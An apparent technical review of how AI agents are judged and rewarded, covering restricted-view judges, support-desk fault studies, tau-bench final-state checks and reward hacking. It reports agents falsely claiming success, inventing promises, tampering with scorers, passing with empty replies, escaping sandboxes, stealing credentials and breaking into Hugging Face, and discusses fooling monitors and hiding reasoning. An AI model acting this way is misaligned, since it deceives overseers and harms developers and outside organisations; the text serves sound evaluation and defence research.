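With $\alpha = 0.08$, the stronger judge's rate when it sees only the frames, and $\alpha_{k-1} = 0.72$, a result of 0.69 requires $p = 0.92$. But some of the increase from 0.08 to 0.69 comes from the plan and success status, which were in the log before the checker's verdict. Setting $\alpha = 0.25$ to account for these gives $p \approx 0.81$, a fairer estimate of the verdict's own influence. Under either estimate, the stronger judge usually deferred to the weaker one.

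A more accurate checker would still raise the stronger judge's false accept rate, but by less. The weaker judge accepted only 14% of the failures when it saw just the frames. With that rate and $p = 0.92$, Xu's formula gives the stronger judge a false accept rate of about 20%, still more than twice its rate without the checker.

### The judge sees only what can settle the requirement

Xu's remedy, least-privilege judging, is named after the security rule that a program should get only the access it needs. Whoever writes a requirement also declares the type of evidence that can settle it, and a program then sends the judge only that evidence. In the notation for restricted views, the view becomes $f_{t(r)}(y)$, where $t(r)$ is the evidence type of requirement $r$. A judge deciding whether the woman drinks receives the frames, and a judge deciding whether the agent planned before generating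 receives the log. A metadata tool can check the number of frames.

The table shows the results for the planner that always regenerates. All rates are shares of the 36 episodes.

| Judge | Evidence for the visual requirement | Failures accepted in the first round | Judge pass rate | True pass rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
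| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames, log and checker's verdict | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

Removing the log tripled the cost for the smaller judge because the agent now had to regenerate most of the failed clips, whereas the original loop skipped most of these repairs. The cost per correct video stayed at about 1.3 because the agent also produced about three times as many correct videos.

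A subtitle is part of the picture, so the judge still sees it when the log is hidden. Xu therefore ran a text detector on each frame and blurred any text it found. When a subtitle claimed success, blurring reduced the smaller judge's false accept rate from 50% to 14%, the same as with no subtitle. The judge still accepted 97% of the correct clips. Blurring would have to be turned off for requirements about visible text, such as a shop sign that must read "Open", and the judge would then see any misleading subtitles again.

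Xu also tried having the model describe the frames and then judge from the description. False accepts fell only from 50% to 28%, because the model read the subtitle while describing the frames, so the description, which is an extractor's output, included the agent's claim. Acceptance of correct clips also fell, from 97% to 77%.

The restriction barely lowered accuracy on requirements about the process. Xu edited logs so that they met or broke four such requirements, with 70 clips for each. The smaller judge was always right on three of them, with or without the frames. On the fourth, whether the agent had planned before generating, it was right 89% of the time with the log alone and 93% with both, a difference of about three clips. These questions were easy because the answer was written directly in the log.

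### How far the guarantee reaches

Xu calls least-privilege judging a guarantee, but it guarantees only that text withheld from the judge can't change its verdict, whatever the text says and whichever model does the judging. The judge can still misread the frames, as the remaining false accept rates of 14% and 8% show, or have the agreement bias that Andrade and colleagues found in judges without access to an agent's reasoning. Xu did not train a policy against the restricted judge. Such a policy might learn to produce frames that look like drinking at the moments the judge samples.

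The guarantee also depends on who assigns the evidence types. Xu suggests the planner could add a type to each requirement when it breaks down the user's request, but the planner is part of the agent being judged. If it labels "she drinks from the mug" as a process requirement, the judge will look for the answer in the log. A user or a separate program should therefore assign the types before the agent starts.

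Some requirements need more than one type of evidence. VideoWeaver's measures include whether sound and picture match, which requires both the frames and the audio, and whether the video reflects the user's reference images or recordings, which requires those files too. A developer can let the judge see a combination, but each added type of evidence brings the judge closer to seeing everything.

A judge can detect other faults only by comparing the agent's actions with their effects. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on runs in which an agent's claims contradicted the final state of its environment. Two verifiers that had access to the log flagged clean runs more often than these faulty ones. The paper's own verifier, which checks actions against the final state, did far better. If a system routed each requirement to either the log or the state, no judge could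 make that comparison.

It may therefore make more sense to sort evidence by who produced it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate computers and phones. A file read or a screenshot taken after an action counts as attested evidence, while the agent's statement that it has finished is only asserted. The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement as met on an assertion alone. Similarly, for agents that use graphical interfaces, *EVIDENT* (2026) counts an agent's thoughts as evidence only if the same information is visible on the screen.

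On Android tasks, VeriCUA wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary judge using the same model. On desktop tasks, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. These lower rates can't be credited to the labels alone, because VeriCUA also gathers its own evidence and gives no verdict on a fifth of these cases, which count as rejections. Its model still reads the agent's claims, which could affect how it interprets an unclear screenshot. Xu's method prevents that by removing the claims.

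Even a log can contain text that the agent wrote, such as the narration it passed to a tool in Xu's examples. An agent could put a false check result in that narration, and the judge of a process requirement would see it in an otherwise genuine record. The software that runs the agent should write the log itself and, where possible, withhold such free text from the judge. Frames have a similar problem, because a generated whiteboard could show the plan in a form that the text detector misses.

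Withholding too much can also do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models revise their answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the user's instructions. The share of the instructions' constraints that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. These were text tasks, but a video agent that acts on feedback from a judge without the audio or the reference images could have the same problem. A developer should therefore test each view by checking that the verdict changes with the relevant evidence but not with irrelevant text.

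## Support agents judged on the final reply alone

Suppose a support agent refunds a customer the right amount and writes to confirm it, but skips the eligibility check that company rules require before any refund. The customer gets the same reply as if the agent had done the check, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart. Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge* that such a judge can still appear to catch many such faults.

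### A refund desk with known faults

Mohammadi simulated a refund desk where the agent has seven tools, for finding a customer, looking up an order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund, escalating the case to a person and sending a reply. The agent has a written procedure for when to use each tool, but the software doesn't enforce it. The refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, as a real payment system would.

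A fixed script produced 100 correct runs in situations such as a full-price refund, a refund minus a restocking fee and an order that had already been refunded. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each type of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the tool calls. Every fault is therefore known exactly without labeling the runs by hand.

| Fault | What the agent does | Reply | Refund or escalation still correct |
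|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged | Yes |
| Invented product | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | Unchanged | Yes |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Unchanged | Only if no restocking fee applies |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | Unchanged | No |
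| Early stop | Stops before acting and says it is looking into the case | Changed | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Changed | Yes |

### Recall without detection

Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, judged every run from only the request and the reply. It was told in its prompt that not seeing the steps was not evidence of a fault. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types that leave the reply unchanged, but it also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, so those detection rates overstate how well it could recognize the faults.

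Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, compares each faulty run $\tau_i$ with the correct run $\tau_i^0$ it came from:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

Here $\hat y$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. The judge flagged 25 of the 50 replies with an invented promise, but also 17 of the 50 original replies, so $\Delta$ is $(25-17)/50 = 0.16$. For the wrong-tool fault, it flagged 17 faulty runs and the same 17 correct ones, so $\Delta$ is zero.

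A stronger judge model would not change that zero, because the restricted view $f(y)$ is the same for both runs. Only a judge with other evidence, such as the order database, could do better.

Recall varied among the hidden faults because the judge flagged refunds more often than escalations, even when the agent had acted correctly. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct refund runs but 10 of the 66 correct escalations. The skipped check and the wrong amount occur only in refund runs, so their recall was about 75%. Recall was 34% for the two hidden faults that occur in every situation.

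After an update to the software that runs the model, the same judge's recall on hidden faults fell to 20–26%, and $\Delta$ stayed at zero. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) studied agents that extract data from technical datasheets, and scoring only their output flagged none of 50 planted failures. So a judge that cannot see a fault can have a recall of 0%, 20% or 76%, depending on how often it flags correct work.

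Separating harmful faults from harmless ones doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the others. After pairing, the figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05. Early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply, account for all of the remaining discrimination.

Paired discrimination also measures the incentive in training. If a run earns 1 when the judge passes it and 0 when the judge flags it, correct runs earn exactly $\Delta$ more on average than their faulty versions. With $\Delta=0$, the policy gains nothing by checking eligibility, and even a small penalty for long runs would teach it to skip the check. Mohammadi did not train a policy, but this follows from the definition of $\Delta$.

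### Every step checked, but not the promise

The same model then judged the full runs, including the agent's thoughts, tool calls and results, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

| Fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: $\Delta$ | All steps: recall | All steps: $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented product | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
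| Skipped check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wrong amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The step judge flagged every hidden fault and none of the 100 correct runs. The test is probably easier than real use, because every correct run follows the same short script and any departure stands out. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6%, even though the judge raised no false alarms. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would then be right.

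The judge did much worse on invented promises, although its prompt required every claim in the reply to have support. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", but nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The judge caught a promised apology voucher all eight times, but it caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it, so it had read the sentence without checking it. A policy trained with this judge could promise replacement deliveries and courier collections with almost no loss of reward.

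Judging each run three times and taking the majority vote didn't help. It took three times as long and caught 16% of the invented promises. In 32 of the 42 misses, none of the three judgments had flagged the run.

### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The reply-only judge and the step judge differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw. After publishing predictions, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and visible material on the 300 faulty runs and 141 correct ones to separate the two effects.

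| What the judge sees | Instruction | Correct runs flagged | $\Delta$, hidden faults | $\Delta$, early stops | $\Delta$, invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

When the judge couldn't see the steps, neither instruction helped it find the hidden faults. The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the judge gave different verdicts on identical prompts.

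With the steps in view, the judge found most hidden faults even when told to judge only the reply. It flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong amount and 32 of the 50 with an invented product, but only 6 of the 50 with a wrong tool. When told to check each step, the judge also found the rest. That instruction did not improve detection of invented promises, and the difference between 0.26 and 0.18 could be chance.

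Seeing every step did not help a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the original test, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99% and its F1 score was 0.85, well above the reply-only judge's 0.71, but its $\Delta$ was about −0.01. If its verdict were used as a reward, it would be almost constant, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

The smaller judge named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so it could often locate a fault even though it flagged nearly everything. Size alone is probably not the obstacle, because *CompliBench* (2026), which tests how well judges detect rule violations in dialogues, found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge matched or outperformed frontier models. Without such training, judges tended to flag compliant turns and miss real violations.

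A judge may be able to detect a failure without seeing the whole run, but it needs to see more to explain the failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) gave models either full logs of multi-part agent systems or reduced logs in common monitoring formats. With reduced logs, the models still detected failures almost perfectly, but named the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With full logs, they named it 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Reduced logs might therefore support a pass-or-fail reward but not one that assigns blame to a particular step.

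### Faults that nobody planted

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5-14B as the agent in 60 runs. A program with eight procedural rules, together with a check of the outcome, found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent had stopped early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of them, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the 47 others. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the issue.

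That is a large drop from the 44 of 50 planted early stops the step judge caught under the same conditions. The sample is small, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the program can't detect wrong tools or invented promises. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust the step judge's near-perfect scores outside this test. Those scores also come from one simulated desk, small models and runs with a single fault each. These limits don't apply to the zero for hidden faults, which depends only on the judge receiving identical inputs.

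Identical replies are rarer when a model writes them. None of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's wording, and whenever it issued a refund, it stated the amount it had paid. A wrong refund would therefore usually change the reply. But the customer's request doesn't include the correct amount, so a reply-only judge would still have no basis for calling the refund wrong.

Agents often violate procedure but still reach the correct outcome on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks scored largely on the final state of a database. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Many violations were probably harmless, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Others were riskier, such as adding up prices in the text instead of using the required calculator.

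A judge that sees the agent's steps can also give too much weight to procedural rules. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two support agents differed by nine points on the benchmark's own reward, but one judge ranked them in the opposite order because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect the reward. A developer who shows the judge every step therefore has to decide which rule violations to penalize.

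A program can replace the judge for rules that are easy to state. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores a run by the weighted share of procedural rules it satisfies, such as searching before answering. This score made up half of the reward used to train a 4-billion-parameter model, and correct answers and similarity to a reference run made up the other half. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and average compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. However, the tools performed only simple arithmetic, and experts would have to write the rules for real procedures.

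### Full transcripts and false claims of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges on mistakes that agents had made themselves. Between 45% and 48% of failed tau2-bench runs for an airline and a shop ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task. The table gives five judges' AUROC for distinguishing these false claims from real successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

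| Judge | Full run | Without the closing message | Without any text from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Each figure is based on about 200 runs, so most differences between the views are too small to mean much. It matters more that the results are poor overall. None of the judges did well with the full run, and giving three of them the complete task specification didn't help much. These judges are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

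Advani found that judges treated confident language as a sign of completion, but hiding that language didn't make them good at checking the tool results. Li randomly showed or hid an agent's final message and found no average effect on false acceptance.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If a company could review 10% of runs by hand, the classifier would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. But rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both the classifier and the judges. The classifier could help a company choose runs for review, but a policy trained against it could easily improve its score by changing its style.

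### Checking each claim in the reply

A judge of the steps may overlook the reply, so a developer can check the reply separately. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does this by prompting a judge to check whether the agent claimed a real-world action without an earlier successful tool call for it. The judge also receives a program's record of tool use when one is available. This check targets the kind of promise that Mohammadi's step judge missed, such as the cancelled subscription.

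Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, used a reply check as a training reward. Their agent answers customers' questions about a referral programme. The core of the reward is

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c),$$

where $p$ measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its reply. $c$ measures how many of the human operator's verified claims the reply covers, with an adjustment for whether it meets the customer's need. The full reward adds a bonus for retrieving evidence and penalties for breaking response rules or writing too much.

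Both parts of the core are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only coverage, a GPT-5.5 judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for unsupported claims or rule violations. Rewarding only $p$ lowered this to 24.8%, but the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need fell from 86.8% to 61.8%. With the final reward, the judge flagged 8.6% of answers, and 71.5% of outcomes addressed the customer's need. A version of the same model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 addressed the need more often (80.4%), but more of its answers were flagged (13.6%).

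In a nine-day trial with real customers, human reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations, compared with 3.1% of the imitation version's. Stoianov and colleagues had added penalties based on earlier human reviews, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the claim check.

Checking the reply is more useful for this agent, whose tools can only read records, than for one that can issue refunds. An agent that can move money also needs a check on its steps, because it can refund the right amount without confirming eligibility and still write a reply in which every claim is true.

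## Agents judged on the files and database they leave behind

A refund leaves a record in the company's database, so a program can check whether the customer got the right amount without reading the agent's reply. This kind of final-state check compares the state of the environment once the agent has stopped, which is the restricted view $f(y)$, with the state that a correct run would have produced. If no language model reads the result, the agent can't raise its score with persuasive text.

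### One return and one correct database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, around such a check. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and GPT-4 plays the customer from a script. The agent has tools that read or change the database. It also has a written policy, but the tools enforce only some of its rules.

In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her script is to ask how much she would save either way and choose whichever saves more. The return saves \$54.04 and the exchange \$41.64, so the only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card.

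The reward is the product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

$r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one a correct return would produce. $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Applying the rule to some possible runs gives these rewards:

| What the agent does | Database matches | Both figures appear | Reward |
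|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle after Mei confirms | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Exchanges the bed and chair instead | No | Yes | 0 |
| Claims to have returned the bottle but does nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Returns the bottle and falsely promises a gift voucher | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The check scores the third run correctly, although runs like it fool judges who read the agent's confident reply. Comparing the whole database also catches side effects, such as a change to another customer's order. But the last two runs get full marks too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward for a return the customer never confirmed.

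The check also works only if every task has exactly one correct outcome. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues revised each customer's script until they could find no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. That is feasible for 165 tasks but laborious for a training set with thousands.

### Full marks for an empty reply

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

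Some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the one it started with. An agent that does nothing leaves the same database as one that looks up the fare, explains the rule and declines. If a developer trained the GPT-4o agent on this reward, the agent could gain three points by doing nothing for every customer.

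The required strings are a weak point too. The researchers' conference slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include τ-bench among the benchmarks that an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. An agent that isn't sure how much Mei would save could recite a long list of amounts.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that in seven, a passing result didn't reliably indicate a completed task, and in seven, an agent could pass without the ability the task was meant to test or fail despite having it. For state checks, they recommend accepting every state that a successful run could reach, checking parts of the environment that should not have changed, and choosing tasks that a trivial edit can't satisfy. Running an empty agent before training takes almost no compute and would have exposed the airline problem immediately.

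### The right database after the wrong procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how many of τ-bench's successes break the rules. GPT-5 served as the judge and read the policy, the correct actions and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent:

- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- took the actions it claimed to have taken
- reported data accurately
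- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions

A run kept its success only if it passed all six checks.

| Agent and domain | Successes by final state (%) | Successes after all six checks (%) | Successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
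| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

In the shop, Mistral beats Kimi on the final state but clearly loses once the procedure counts. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 94–95% of the flags for each agent. The review covered only flagged runs, so it gives little evidence of how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have favoured it.

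The last column treats misstating a fee rule the same as taking an action that the policy forbids, so it is not the share of runs that harmed a customer. Many of the violations would still matter to a real customer. Mistral invented prices and confirmation numbers, and GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never called the tool.

Later versions of the benchmark are broader. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, such as when an agent guides someone through fixing a phone. Cao and colleagues describe checks on specific actions and on what the agent wrote, in addition to the database. Even with these additions, an agent can violate procedure and still get a perfect score. *Willful Disobedience* found violations in most of the τ²-bench runs with perfect scores that it examined.

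*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that τ-bench itself still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with more than one correct outcome, despite revisions. It also criticizes how τ-bench combines scores, which overestimates some models. Cao and colleagues found runs that passed by accident because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act.

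### Code, slides and documents

A sales presentation has no single correct version that could be stored in a database and checked against. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, argue that a checker written in advance reflects its writer's idea of success, while the value of open-ended computer work often depends on the person who asked for it. They propose that people compare the results of two agents without knowing which agent produced which. Their paper describes this design but doesn't test it on real agents, and waiting for a person to judge every run would greatly slow training. In practice, a developer would probably have a language model read and judge the finished file.

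An agent can still make claims to a judge that never sees its status reports by putting them in the deliverable. The judge might read "Finance has verified these figures" in the speaker notes of a slide deck, and similar claims can appear in a spreadsheet's cell comments or in the comments above each function in a program. A developer can strip comments from code before judging it, but not if the user also asked for good documentation. Speaker notes are often part of the request too. A filter would have the same problem here as with letters and orders in fiction.

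Code has a great advantage in that a program can run it. Astral Codex Ten summarizes OpenAI cofounder John Schulman as distinguishing training tasks with automated graders, which a model can hack, from tasks with looser rubric-based graders, which it can only flatter or game. Software often needs both, with tests to check behaviour and a judge to assess readability, which gives the model two graders to exploit.

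Tests alone can also miss faults. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, incomplete testing overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Reading the code can help with this. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs or editing the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, while additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

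### Checkers within the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the files that determine its score. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task's setup. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the cheating.

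*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a team at UC Berkeley demonstrated an agent built to exploit eight prominent benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

The team blamed individual bugs less than the benchmarks' design, which did not properly isolate the agent from the system that evaluated it. The team designed its agent to cheat, so the audit shows what an agent could do but not how often ordinary agents do it. Still, a high score on these benchmarks proves little unless someone also checks how the agent got it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that stick to the intent of the instructions.

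Isolating the check from the agent is mostly ordinary engineering. A developer can wait until the agent has stopped, copy only the deliverable to a clean machine, and keep the checker and reference answers where the agent never had access. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all leftover data between tasks, and cite a version of KernelBench that left correct answers in memory the agent could reach. If the deliverable is code, it runs during the check, so the developer should also run it separately from the program that computes the score.

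Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, measured how often current models take such opportunities. Its press release of 1 December reports that Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. The release doesn't give the highest rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts them at 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. The article gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model the press release doesn't list.

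The spread is very wide, so a developer can't assume that a capable model will behave well when the checker is weak. Even a 0.8% rate matters in training. At that rate, 100,000 runs would contain about 800 exploits, and the update rule would reinforce any that scored better than honest attempts. The comparison is only rough, because Gray Swan tested finished models on its own scenarios. Gray Swan evaluates models privately for AI companies, but it funds its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them.

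### A break-in that the answers would not reveal

An agent can take harmful steps and still leave the correct final state, even when nobody tampers with the checker. In τ-bench, only some tools change the database, so an agent that looks up another customer's address leaves every record unchanged and still gets full marks from a final-state check.

In the most serious known case, from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's independent investigation, released that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

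METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers, but the LessWrong forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes a model that reasoned it should find the answers online and bypassed permissions to get them.

A judge that sees only final answers would have to pass a correct answer whether the agent worked it out or obtained it through a break-in. A full comparison of the test environment might not have helped either, because the damage was on another company's computers. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

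Anthropic's experience also shows the importance of keeping and reading the record. After disclosing that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests, the company found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* says an earlier search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company noticed them in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses.

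The original search didn't misread those transcripts. It never covered them, and the evaluation results evidently hadn't prompted anyone to look for seven months.

### What flawed environments can teach

If a reward depends only on the result, training reinforces any harmful shortcut that produces a passing result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how far the resulting behaviour spreads. At Anthropic, they trained Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable.

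The model learned to cheat in training, as expected. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it went much further and left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. One simulation reproduced conditions from the Hugging Face incident. In others, the model tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorized attack.

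Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when it had no obvious grader or other route to a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, but they warn that ordinary alignment tests would barely reveal the problem, since an agent that looks safe in conversation can still be dangerous when its work is scored.

The choice of environments makes the experiment extreme. Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible proxy for a training run whose developer had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking, and they only tentatively link such training to the real incidents. The attacks were also simulated. Even so, the comparison with the earlier version of the same model is strong evidence that exploitable rewards can produce this behaviour. Their advice includes monitoring transcripts and attacking environments before training on them, so a developer can't rely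 on the deliverables alone.

### A veto that cannot add reward

A developer can score the deliverable and check the actions separately. Let $A$ be the score of the artifact, from 0 to 1, and let $V$ be 0 if the check finds a forbidden action and 1 otherwise:

$$R = V \cdot A$$

The reward can never exceed $A$, so a flawless procedure adds no points to a poor report, and an agent gains nothing by praising its own diligence in its log. If the check were instead worth, say, 30% of the total score, an agent could make up for a bad report with a log that looks careful. Even with the veto, an agent that has cheated still has an incentive to write a persuasive log, because doing so could help it avoid a veto.

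A veto, like the zero reward for pleas in stories, deters cheating least where honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a forbidden shortcut always produces a passing artifact, an honest attempt produces one 10% of the time, and the check wrongly vetoes 5% of honest runs. The check then has to catch more than 90% of shortcuts for honest attempts to get a higher average reward. If the task is impossible, no imperfect check is enough. Astral Codex Ten suggests that malformed or impossible tasks may have taught agents to cheat.

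One solution is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. The developer would then have to check the agent's reason, because otherwise the agent could declare every difficult task impossible and get the same unearned credit as τ-bench's empty agent.

Cao and colleagues' six checks are a veto of this kind, because each one can only keep a success or cancel it. Their judge's high precision is encouraging, but they used the checks to evaluate agents, not to train them. In training, such a strict veto could leave too little to learn from. Mistral's airline success rate fell to 9%. At that rate, the chance that eight independent attempts all get zero is $0.91^8$, or about 47%, so nearly half of the prompts would provide no signal for preferring one attempt over another. In the shop, where the success rate was 16%, about a quarter of the prompts would provide none.

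Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their veto treats every violation alike, and suggest weighting violations by risk. An unauthorized refund could cancel the whole reward, while a misworded rule could remove only a tenth of it. Neither penalty can raise the score above $A$. Some of the veto's false alarms came from wording alone, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different, and a smaller penalty would limit how much these errors reduce the reward.

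The hardest choice is what the check should read. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor can be far more effective with an agent's reasoning than with its actions and outputs alone. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that reasoning made little difference for recognizing reward hacking, probably because the hack is usually visible in the code. METR cautions that its dataset has few natural examples and many of the prompted ones are obvious. Reasoning would be expected to help most with subtle cheating, so Baker and colleagues' result is the safer guide to what an action-only check will miss.

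But the reasoning should stay out of the reward here too, as with web agents. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalized for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A veto based only on recorded actions avoids this, although it will catch less.

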